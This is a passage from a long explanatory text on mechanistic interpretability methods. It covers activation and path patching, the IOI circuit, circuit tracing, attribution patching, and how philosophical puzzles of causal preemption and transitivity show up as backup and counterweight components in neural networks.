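| Path patching from a to b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Activation patching gives a total effect of 5 for a, and path patching splits this into 2 that goes directly to the output and 3 that goes through b. The two parts add up to the total because everything here is linear.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the output and found the Name Movers. Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the S-Inhibition heads. They continued this way back to the early layers.

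At each stage, they also tested what the heads do. For example, they calculated what each Name Mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens that output promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

### What the S-Inhibition heads pass on

The S-Inhibition heads might tell the Name Movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. In ordinary sentences both instructions have the same result. Wang and colleagues therefore patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Exchanging the two names in the first clause moves the first "John" but keeps the repeated name the same, and using new names in the same order does the reverse. The resulting logit differences were:

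| | Position as in the original | Position inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·N

P is 1 when the position is the original one and −1 when it is inverted. N is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the inverted one. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, and inverting the position alone is enough to make the model favour "John". The heads mostly pass on information about position in the sentence. Showing this took several counterfactual sentences, because a single large effect couldn't separate the two cues.

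### Three tests of the circuit

A list of important heads may omit some that matter or include some that do nothing, so Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. In each test, they used mean ablation and measured the average logit difference.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, which gives the 87% figure. Miller and colleagues later showed that this figure is sensitive to the ablation method. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads came within 0.1, so it is better by faithfulness alone, despite its known gaps.

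Completeness is meant to catch such gaps. If a model contains two duplicate mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that mechanism in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails and the model still succeeds. Completeness therefore requires that for *every* set of heads K in the circuit, the circuit without K performs like the model without K. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every set, so they tested random sets and whole groups of heads, which produced only small differences for the full circuit and larger ones for the smaller circuit. The full circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they searched for the worst sets and found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score.

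Minimality means that every head is needed. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to ablate first, so that removing the head being tested would then change the result. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest change was about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out names that occur twice, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. They put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing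 the circuit.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues didn't work out why.

Later researchers have questioned the boundary between the 26 heads and the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with their values on sentences with unrelated names. Replacing all 144 lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 lowered it by about 4.7. If the other 118 heads were irrelevant, replacing them as well would have made little difference. When the researchers denoised one head at a time, the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads had effects near zero, because their output is useful only when later heads are working too. That measure alone would therefore have missed the beginning of the circuit.

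### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow individual concepts, rather than coarser units such as heads and layers, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the state's capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

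Single neurons are hard to study in this way because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, in which about 30 million artificial units called features imitate the original model's MLPs. Each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept.

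For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, then removed the weak connections and grouped related features. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

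They tested this graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the prompt with something that wasn't a capital.

The most informative experiment replaced the intermediate step. The researchers used a prompt about Oakland to identify the features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. Later parts of the model must be able to find a state's capital from the state.

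### What the replacement model can't settle

The "Sacramento" result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so it holds even if the replacement model is inaccurate. The account of how the model normally reaches "Austin" depends more on the replacement model's accuracy.

On each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this preserves the original MLP outputs. The corrected replacement model therefore gives the original answer by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and they may hide important steps.

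The graph also treats the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In the name-choice circuit, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend, so such a graph would leave out one of the circuit's main steps.

Some of the apparent confirmation of the graph is automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held activations before a chosen layer at the altered values, so effects in those layers had to agree with the graph. For this reason, they say that changes in the model's output are the most important evidence.

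The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the graph may be a product of the method. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this type of replacement model on a small logical network whose real steps were known, and found that it can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. This error would make a replacement model understate multi-step reasoning, so it doesn't give the same reason to doubt the step through Texas.

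Swapping the features is slightly different from making the model take Dallas to be in California. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "Texas" features to negative values and chose how strongly to activate the replacement features. Replacements that weren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation. The experiment therefore shows that the model answers "Sacramento" when its internal state is changed to contain more "California" and less "Texas" activation.

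The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Later tests of intermediate steps

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas study using the neurons of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B instead of artificial features. They found small groups of neurons that carry out steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing the activity of these groups changed the model's answer. At least for Llama, this removes the worry that the intermediate step exists only in a replacement model.

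Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied a different method to more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's tendency to produce each word, now or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one direction per word. To swap two concepts, they measured how strongly an activation points along each of the two directions and exchanged those amounts, so nobody had to choose them. An activation with 5 units of "Texas" and 1 of "California" would end up with 1 of "Texas" and 5 of "California", and would otherwise stay the same.

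When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the small set of these directions active at each point, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They conclude that the model uses these representations to reason and doesn't merely contain them. Their method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The post *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method didn't work on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

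Other papers have extended these swaps. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Intervening on the components for the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Both parts of the new answer fit Greece, although the picture still showed Canada's flag. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a larger test with 2,400 prompts. The researchers fix the strength of each new concept in advance, using a prompt where that concept occurs naturally, so they can't adjust it until they get the answer they expect.

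*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) measured how often an intermediate step determines the answer in models that reason through a series of internal vectors before answering. In its task, each input updates a running state, and the last update gives the answer. The researchers paired prompts that had the same last input but different preceding states, then replaced one prompt's residual stream with the other's.

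| Where they made the swap | Answer changed | Changed to the other prompt's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the internal steps | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First step | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second step | 91.0% | 71.5% |

By the fifth step, the swap produced the other prompt's answer only 0.5% of the time. The intermediate state therefore affects the answer mainly in the early steps, and what remains of it later is no longer the main influence. The last column is the stronger evidence, because damage alone could change an answer but would seldom produce the predicted one.

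### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which took a great deal of work for one task in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part of it with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Describe the model as a graph of components and the connections between them.
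2. Start at the output and work back towards the input, one connection at a time.
3. Replace what the connection carries with its value from a counterfactual run, and measure how much further the model's output moves from the original, usually by KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the connection replaced. Otherwise, restore it.

The connections that survive form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller one. Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC recovered most of the circuit they compared it with, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits it with rediscovering complete circuits, including the one for choosing names. ACDC doesn't explain what the surviving components do, so a person still has to interpret them.

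### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a new run for every connection it tests, and even patching single components needs one run for each. This is very expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly:

noising effect ≈ (clean activation − counterfactual activation) · gradient

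The formula assumes that the output measure keeps changing at its clean-run rate as the component moves from its clean value to its counterfactual value. Estimating the effects of all components requires only one forward pass on each prompt and a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. For h1 in the three-unit network, the estimate is (1 − 0)·3 = 3, which is exact because that network is linear.

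The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the clean and counterfactual values. Suppose the output measure is the weight a head gives to one word, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the counterfactual run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the true effect is 0.995. But the gradient at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the estimate is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. The method would miss a component that shifts nearly all of the head's attention away from that word.

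Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify this flattening of attention as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The other is cancellation, where a component raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, so small errors in the two estimates can make a real effect look like zero. Kramár and colleagues correct the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient changes.

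Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the counterfactual and clean values. In the example above, these would include the steep middle of the curve. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients but got better results with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats the nonlinear steps as linear by fixing quantities such as attention weights at their values on the current input. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Because attention weights are fixed, RelP leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a head attends.

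### Comparing the methods

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that, even with these errors, the approximation often finds better circuits than a search with exact patching. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods systematically on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and combines the results as the area under a curve, so a method scores well if even its small circuits behave like the full model.

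In the original comparison, the best methods on this part were attribution methods and those that train a mask to decide which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants improved on these results by combining several methods and discarding components whose measured effects were unstable. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP scored highest among the attribution methods.

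The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a variable, such as an intermediate result. The researchers change the representation the method identified and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search did best in the original comparison, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

Famous circuits are becoming less useful for testing newer tools in which a language model plans and runs the experiments, because a model that appears to discover such a circuit may only be repeating what it has read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name-choice circuit from memory, including head numbers. GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and describes the S-Inhibition heads as lowering John's score directly, when they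 actually redirect the Name Movers' attention.

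## Redundant causes and causal chains that do not carry through

Wang and colleagues classed eight heads in GPT-2 small as backups after ablating the Name Movers and measuring what those heads then contributed. Researchers who ablate one head at a time can easily miss such backups. They can also underestimate the Name Movers, because other heads make up for part of the loss. Philosophers found the same weakness in Lewis's definition of causal dependence, using examples in which we can usually tell who caused what without a theory.

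### Two assassins, two rocks and a hiker

Two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator. A taking aim was a cause of the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because B would have fired if A had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate early preemption, in which the actual cause stops the backup before the effect occurs.

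Lewis's causal chains give the right answer here. A's bullet would not have been halfway to its target if A had not taken aim. By then B had already decided not to fire, so the dictator would have lived without the bullet. A chain of dependence therefore runs from A's aim through the bullet to the death, and no such chain starts from B's aim.

Now suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. This is late preemption, because Billy's rock is on course until the bottle breaks. A chain of dependence can't link Suzy's throw to the shattering, because the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her throw. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle.

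Lewis's later theory of influence does better. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown slightly sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas small changes to Billy's throw make no difference. But a large change to Billy's throw could matter, since he might have thrown early enough to hit the bottle first. Lewis has to say such a change is too distant to count. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins mentions a further difficulty, which is that the backup might have produced the effect at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way.

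If the two rocks land together, the shattering is overdetermined. It doesn't depend on either throw alone, so tracing chains of dependence again identifies no cause. Under the influence theory, both throws would probably be causes, since a heavier rock from either child would have changed how the glass broke. Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgement about it. Interpretability researchers can't set it aside so easily, because a list of important components is inadequate if it omits both members of a redundant pair.

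The philosopher Ned Hall's hiker example raises the opposite problem. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Under Lewis's theory, the boulder is still a cause of the survival because a chain of dependence links the two. The same is true under the influence theory, which also uses chains.

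Lewis accepted this result. He thought we resist it because boulders generally endanger hikers, and we confuse that general fact with what happened on this occasion. Others conclude that causation isn't always transitive, meaning that c can cause d, and d can cause e, without c causing e. Lewis could not easily agree, because he relied on transitivity to explain why assassin A killed the dictator.

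### The same cases in a network

Let two components, h1 and h2, each copy the input x, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Here are two ways of combining them:

| h1 | h2 | Either is enough: y = min(h1 + h2, 1) | Both are needed: y = h1·h2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With y = min(h1 + h2, 1), the network behaves like the bottle when both rocks land together. Setting h1 to 0 in the clean run leaves y at 1, so the noising effect is 0. Setting h1 to 1 in the counterfactual run raises y from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is 1. The interaction, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, is −1. The same holds for h2. With y = h1·h2, each component has a noising effect of 1, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of +1. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first structure OR and the second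 AND. Noising alone misses both components of the OR structure, and denoising alone misses both components of the AND structure.

The assassins need a different network, because B acts only if A doesn't:

h1 = x, h2 = x·(1 − h1), y = h1 + h2

In the clean run, h1 is 1, which keeps h2 at 0, and y is 1. Setting h1 to 0 raises h2 to 1 and leaves y at 1. Denoising h1 has an effect of 1, so patching h1 in both directions detects its effect. But h2 is 0 in both the clean and counterfactual runs, so patching it in either direction changes nothing.

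The bullet also has a counterpart here. Suppose h1 reaches the output through another component k, which copies it, while h2 still responds directly to h1. Setting k to 0 in the clean run makes y fall to 0, because h1 hasn't changed and h2 therefore stays at 0. A researcher who finds no noising effect for a component may therefore find a large one for the next component along its path. Suzy's rock has no exact counterpart, since a standard transformer runs every layer even if an earlier one has determined the answer.

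For the hiker, let threat and duck both equal x:

survival = 1 − threat·(1 − duck)

| Run | x | Threat | Duck | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boulder rolls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No boulder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The boulder rolls, duck set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Duck depends on x and has a noising effect of 1, but switching x doesn't change the outcome because its effect of +1 through duck cancels its effect of −1 by the other route. Researchers usually choose pairs of prompts that give different answers, so they would probably discard this pair and never look for the component that keeps the hiker alive.

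### Holding the backup still

Another response to preemption is to hold the backup fixed. If we suppose that B still doesn't fire, the dictator's death does depend on A. Collins describes a theory of this kind by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and notes that Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock have proposed similar ones. In the network, we set h1 to 0 and hold h2 at its clean value of 0, and y falls from 1 to 0. Path patching does the same when it freezes every head except the one of interest.

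Clamping can also create dependences that we don't want to count. If we hold threat at 1 in the hiker network and switch x to 0, duck becomes 0 and the hiker dies. Survival now depends on x, so the boulder again looks like a lifesaver. Collins discusses a similar case in which Billy puts a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she sees it and takes cover. If we hold the explosion fixed, her survival depends on Billy having planted the bomb. Yablo adds a test to exclude such artificial dependences, but it relies on some facts being more natural to hold fixed than others, a notion Collins finds unclear. Someone who clamps components must also choose what to hold fixed, and that choice can determine the result.

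### Are effects in networks additive?

Mueller argues that these puzzles bias interpretability research in predictable ways. Two rocks seldom hit a bottle at the same moment, but the many neurons in a layer act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum output. Changing only one of them then has little effect, so a search that tests neurons one at a time discards both. Engineers can often remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that redundancy is common.

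Some components may be redundant only on the prompts a researcher uses. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name a country. The two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied prompts might distinguish them.

Mueller also gives a good reply to the argument. Several causes of the same effect in a network often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own and a single-component search can find it. When Mueller wrote the paper in 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

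However, researchers usually set a threshold to turn continuous effects into a list of components. If 20 heads each add 0.05 to the logit difference and the threshold is 0.1, none of them makes the list, though together they add 1. Mueller also points out that the omissions may not be random. If models store certain kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will tend to leave those kinds out.

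Redundancy may also change as a model learns. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks attention heads as they learn to use context to interpret ambiguous words. It studies Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. Early in training, ablating two heads together did much more damage to the representations in their layer than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The early result suggests redundancy only if the joint damage exceeded the sum of the separate amounts, because two effects that simply add up would also do more damage together than either would alone.

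### When a chain carries through

Mueller's other concern is that researchers may read a circuit diagram as if causation were transitive, concluding that head A affects the answer because one arrow runs from A to head B and another from B to the answer. Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives sufficient conditions for this inference to be valid.

Suppose that X2 depends on X1, that X3 depends on X2, and that their actual values are x1, x2 and x3. Then X3 depends on X1 if we can find alternative values x1′, x2′ and x3′ such that:

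- setting X1 to x1′ makes X2 equal x2′;
- setting X1 to x1′ and X2 to x2′ makes X3 equal x3′;
- x3′ differs from x3.

This holds because setting X1 to x1′ changes X2 to x2′ without a second intervention, and X3 then becomes x3′. Halpern also proves the converse, that if X3 depends on X1, such values must exist.

Each event in a causal chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example Halpern takes from Michael McDermott, a dog bites Jim's right hand just before he sets off a bomb. Jim had planned to press the button with his right forefinger, but because of the bite he uses his left. The explosion depends on his pressing the button, but it doesn't depend on the bite, because without it Jim would have pressed the button with his right hand. The bite changes only which hand he uses, and the bomb goes off whichever hand that is.

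Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by mixing replacement values. They might switch the prompt to see how a neuron responds, then set the neuron to zero to see whether the output depends on it. Setting the neuron to the value it takes under the switched prompt avoids this error. This fix doesn't help with the hiker, where both links already compare ducking with not ducking. That chain fails because the boulder also affects survival by another route.

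Halpern gives a second set of conditions that rules out both problems. X1 must be able to produce every possible value of X2, and X2 must lie on every causal path from X1 to X3. These conditions guarantee that the chain carries through, but a chain can carry through without them if the effects along different paths don't cancel.

Mueller expects both sets of conditions to fail in most networks, because each neuron has many inputs and there are usually many paths that bypass it. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, such as the entire residual stream after a layer. This is a good argument about the second set, but the first is easier to satisfy, since changing a head will nearly always move the logits slightly. For large networks, the main difficulty is the size of the effect. Suppose A raises B by 1, which raises the answer's logit by 5, while A also lowers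 that logit by 4.9 through other heads. A's total effect on the logit is then only 0.1, even though both links in the chain are strong.

Partial cancellation seems to be common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they tested, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. If the contributions are equally long, the later one removes about a fifth of the earlier one. Interventions confirmed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so the many circuit studies of that model may understate how much neighbouring layers offset each other in newer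 models.

### How a model gets to "4"

Mueller shows that a circuit can miss part of a mechanism when every component in it has to affect the output. Earlier researchers had used sparse autoencoder features to explain how a 70-million-parameter Pythia model continues a numbered list with "4" after 1, 2 and 3. They found one mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. But the main feature for the next item, in layer 3, had no incoming connections in their circuit, so the circuit didn't show how the model computed it.

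Mueller reran the same method but measured effects on that layer 3 feature instead of on the model's answer. The new circuit contained features for specific numbers in the earliest layer, then features for sequences of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences. In a parallel path, features for commas in general led to features for commas within lists of numbers.

This account is more informative, but it doesn't clearly show a failure of transitivity. The earlier features may well have affected the answer slightly, by less than the threshold. Measuring effects on intermediate features also picks up more irrelevant features. Mueller's circuit included features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. Mueller recommends keeping some connections that matter only locally and checking them on different data.

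### Backups and counterweights

McGrath and colleagues found something like the assassins' arrangement in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model. Using 1,209 factual-recall prompts, they calculated each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer by resampling and measured how far that logit fell. In most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, although we would expect it to fall by at least that much, since ablation removes the contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

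In examples studied by McGrath and colleagues, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

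Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the cause here. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component by accident, which would favor networks that can work without it.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that most of these responses are backups switching on. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons in each model carry more than half of the judgement. A backup that switches on only after a failure should keep its contribution steady until the signal from these neurons is nearly gone, and then increase it. Later units instead responded almost linearly to the signal's strength, which counts against the backup explanation. Lines fitted to the units' contributions at three signal strengths predicted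 their contributions at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

They conclude that many later units already oppose the signal in the ordinary run, and that this opposition shrinks as the signal does. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the output, and a later unit, which they call a counterweight, subtracts 40% of whatever the neuron adds. The output is 3. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by 3 instead of 5 because the counterweight's subtraction of 2 also disappears. No component has taken over from the neuron, although the smaller drop can make it look that way. The noising and denoising effects are both 3, so the interaction is 0, compared with −1 in the assassins' network.

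Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights connect them to words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2 small's name-choice circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the other heads may still be real backups.

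*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in a single 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As the study removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another, backup heads contributed more, while other heads that normally suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no effect. Selected backup heads did not contribute more when the retrieval heads' output was removed only from their input, so the backups don't seem to respond simply to a gap in their own direct input.

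### What an interaction can and can't reveal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of name-choice prompts with unrelated names in the counterfactual. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Movers, had the largest denoising effect of any head, +2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 left a noising effect of only +0.294, which ranked 12th. Restoring this head's output in the counterfactual run shifts the model toward the right name more than restoring any other head's output does, but removing it from the clean run has little effect.

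A large negative interaction does not always mean redundancy, even though the OR structure has one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating all the Name Movers and measuring the other heads again. If a head is redundant with the Name Movers, its noising effect should grow when they are ablated. Three of the backup heads had negative interactions, but their effects changed by at most 0.02. Another backup head had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31. A fifth went from making the right name less likely to making it more likely.

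A small network can show why the sign is ambiguous. Let h1 and h2 copy x again, and let

y = h1 / (1 + h2)

In the clean run y is 1/2, and setting h1 to 0 lowers it to 0, so the noising effect is 0.5. In the counterfactual run h2 is 0, so setting h1 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. The interaction is therefore −0.5. But h2 only weakens h1's effect. It can't replace h1, because y is 0 whenever h1 is 0. Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, might produce negative interactions similarly.

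Positive interactions are ambiguous too. The heads that detect the repeated name have them, as we would expect of parts of an AND structure. The Negative Name Movers also have positive interactions, but their denoising effects are negative. Inserting their clean output into the counterfactual run does more harm than that output does in the clean run.

A researcher has to change heads together to find out which ones depend on one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the joint noising effect with the sum of the separate ones. In the OR structure, each component has a noising effect of 0 but the joint effect is 1, a difference of +1. In the AND structure, the separate effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1, a difference of −1. These signs are the reverse of those for a single component's interaction, which makes the papers easy to misread. In all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition head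 and one earlier head that supplies the S-Inhibition heads with information, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, as we would expect if the heads work in sequence.

The same comparison helps to explain why ablating the whole set of heads does less damage than ablating the circuit:

| Heads ablated | Average fall in the logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
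| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, the last figure would be 6.19. So the heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working, but push the output towards the wrong name once it is ablated. Ablating them as well then raises the logit difference by about 1.07. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result doesn't come from a few odd prompts.

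These figures also show that effects in networks are not always additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions are small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when later layers respond almost linearly to the change. Replacing every name evidently meets neither condition. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from written programs, but for 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was effectively zero. A method can therefore do well on them even if it can't handle redundancy.

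### Changing two heads at once

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much a researcher can miss by patching one place at a time. Suppose one head's output is a straight-line function of another's, and the final output is a polynomial of degree three or lower in the two heads' outputs. The polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching the heads separately can establish at most seven independent facts about them, which leaves 30% of the possibilities open however many runs the researcher does. With five heads there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 facts, which leaves 71.4% open. Joint patching, which sets several heads to chosen values at once, can determine all the coefficients.

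Connections in trained models aren't perfectly straight, which helps single-site patching. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, it always gave at least some evidence of every cubic polynomial considered, but that evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction suggested by the connection itself had a mean square over ten times as large under joint patching as under single-site patching.

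Their test of whether one head's measured effect survives a change upstream compares four readings of the logit difference, here for an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover:

contrast = (both changed) − (only S-Inhibition changed) − (only Name Mover changed) + (neither changed)

When only the S-Inhibition head changes, Kadu and colleagues hold the Name Mover's output at its clean value. The contrast is zero if changing the Name Mover has the same effect whether or not the S-Inhibition head has changed. In the median run, the root-mean-square contrast over the tested values was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest single contrast in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met the size limits they had set in advance.

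They still call the result exploratory. They designed the original analysis after seeing the data, and a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of its contrasts were too close to rounding error. The test also sets the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, so it leaves out the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the Name Movers attend to. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the interaction of −2.281 for head 9 in layer 9, which reflects everything else that differs between the two prompts.

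### Looking for what single changes miss

The remedy that takes the least compute is to patch in both directions, which roughly doubles the number of runs. It finds the components of both OR and AND structures, but it misses a backup like assassin B, whose activation is the same in both runs. Mueller therefore also recommends forcing inactive components to a high activation. In the assassins' network, setting h2 to 1 when x is 0 raises y to 1. This shows that h2 could produce the answer, though it did not do so in the clean run.

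Joint patching can test any suspected pair, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three, and over 10^43 sets of all sizes. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, like the one Vig and colleagues used. But in a perfect OR structure, noising any one component alone has no effect, so a greedy search that relies on noising has no basis for choosing the first component. Starting from denoising effects would avoid this.

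Group knockouts are more practical when the researcher has a good idea of which components belong together. Wang and colleagues had worked out what the Name Movers did before ablating them together. If they had grouped the heads wrongly, they might have missed the backups. Ablating a large group also pushes the network further from its normal states, which makes it harder to tell a backup from a side effect of the ablation.

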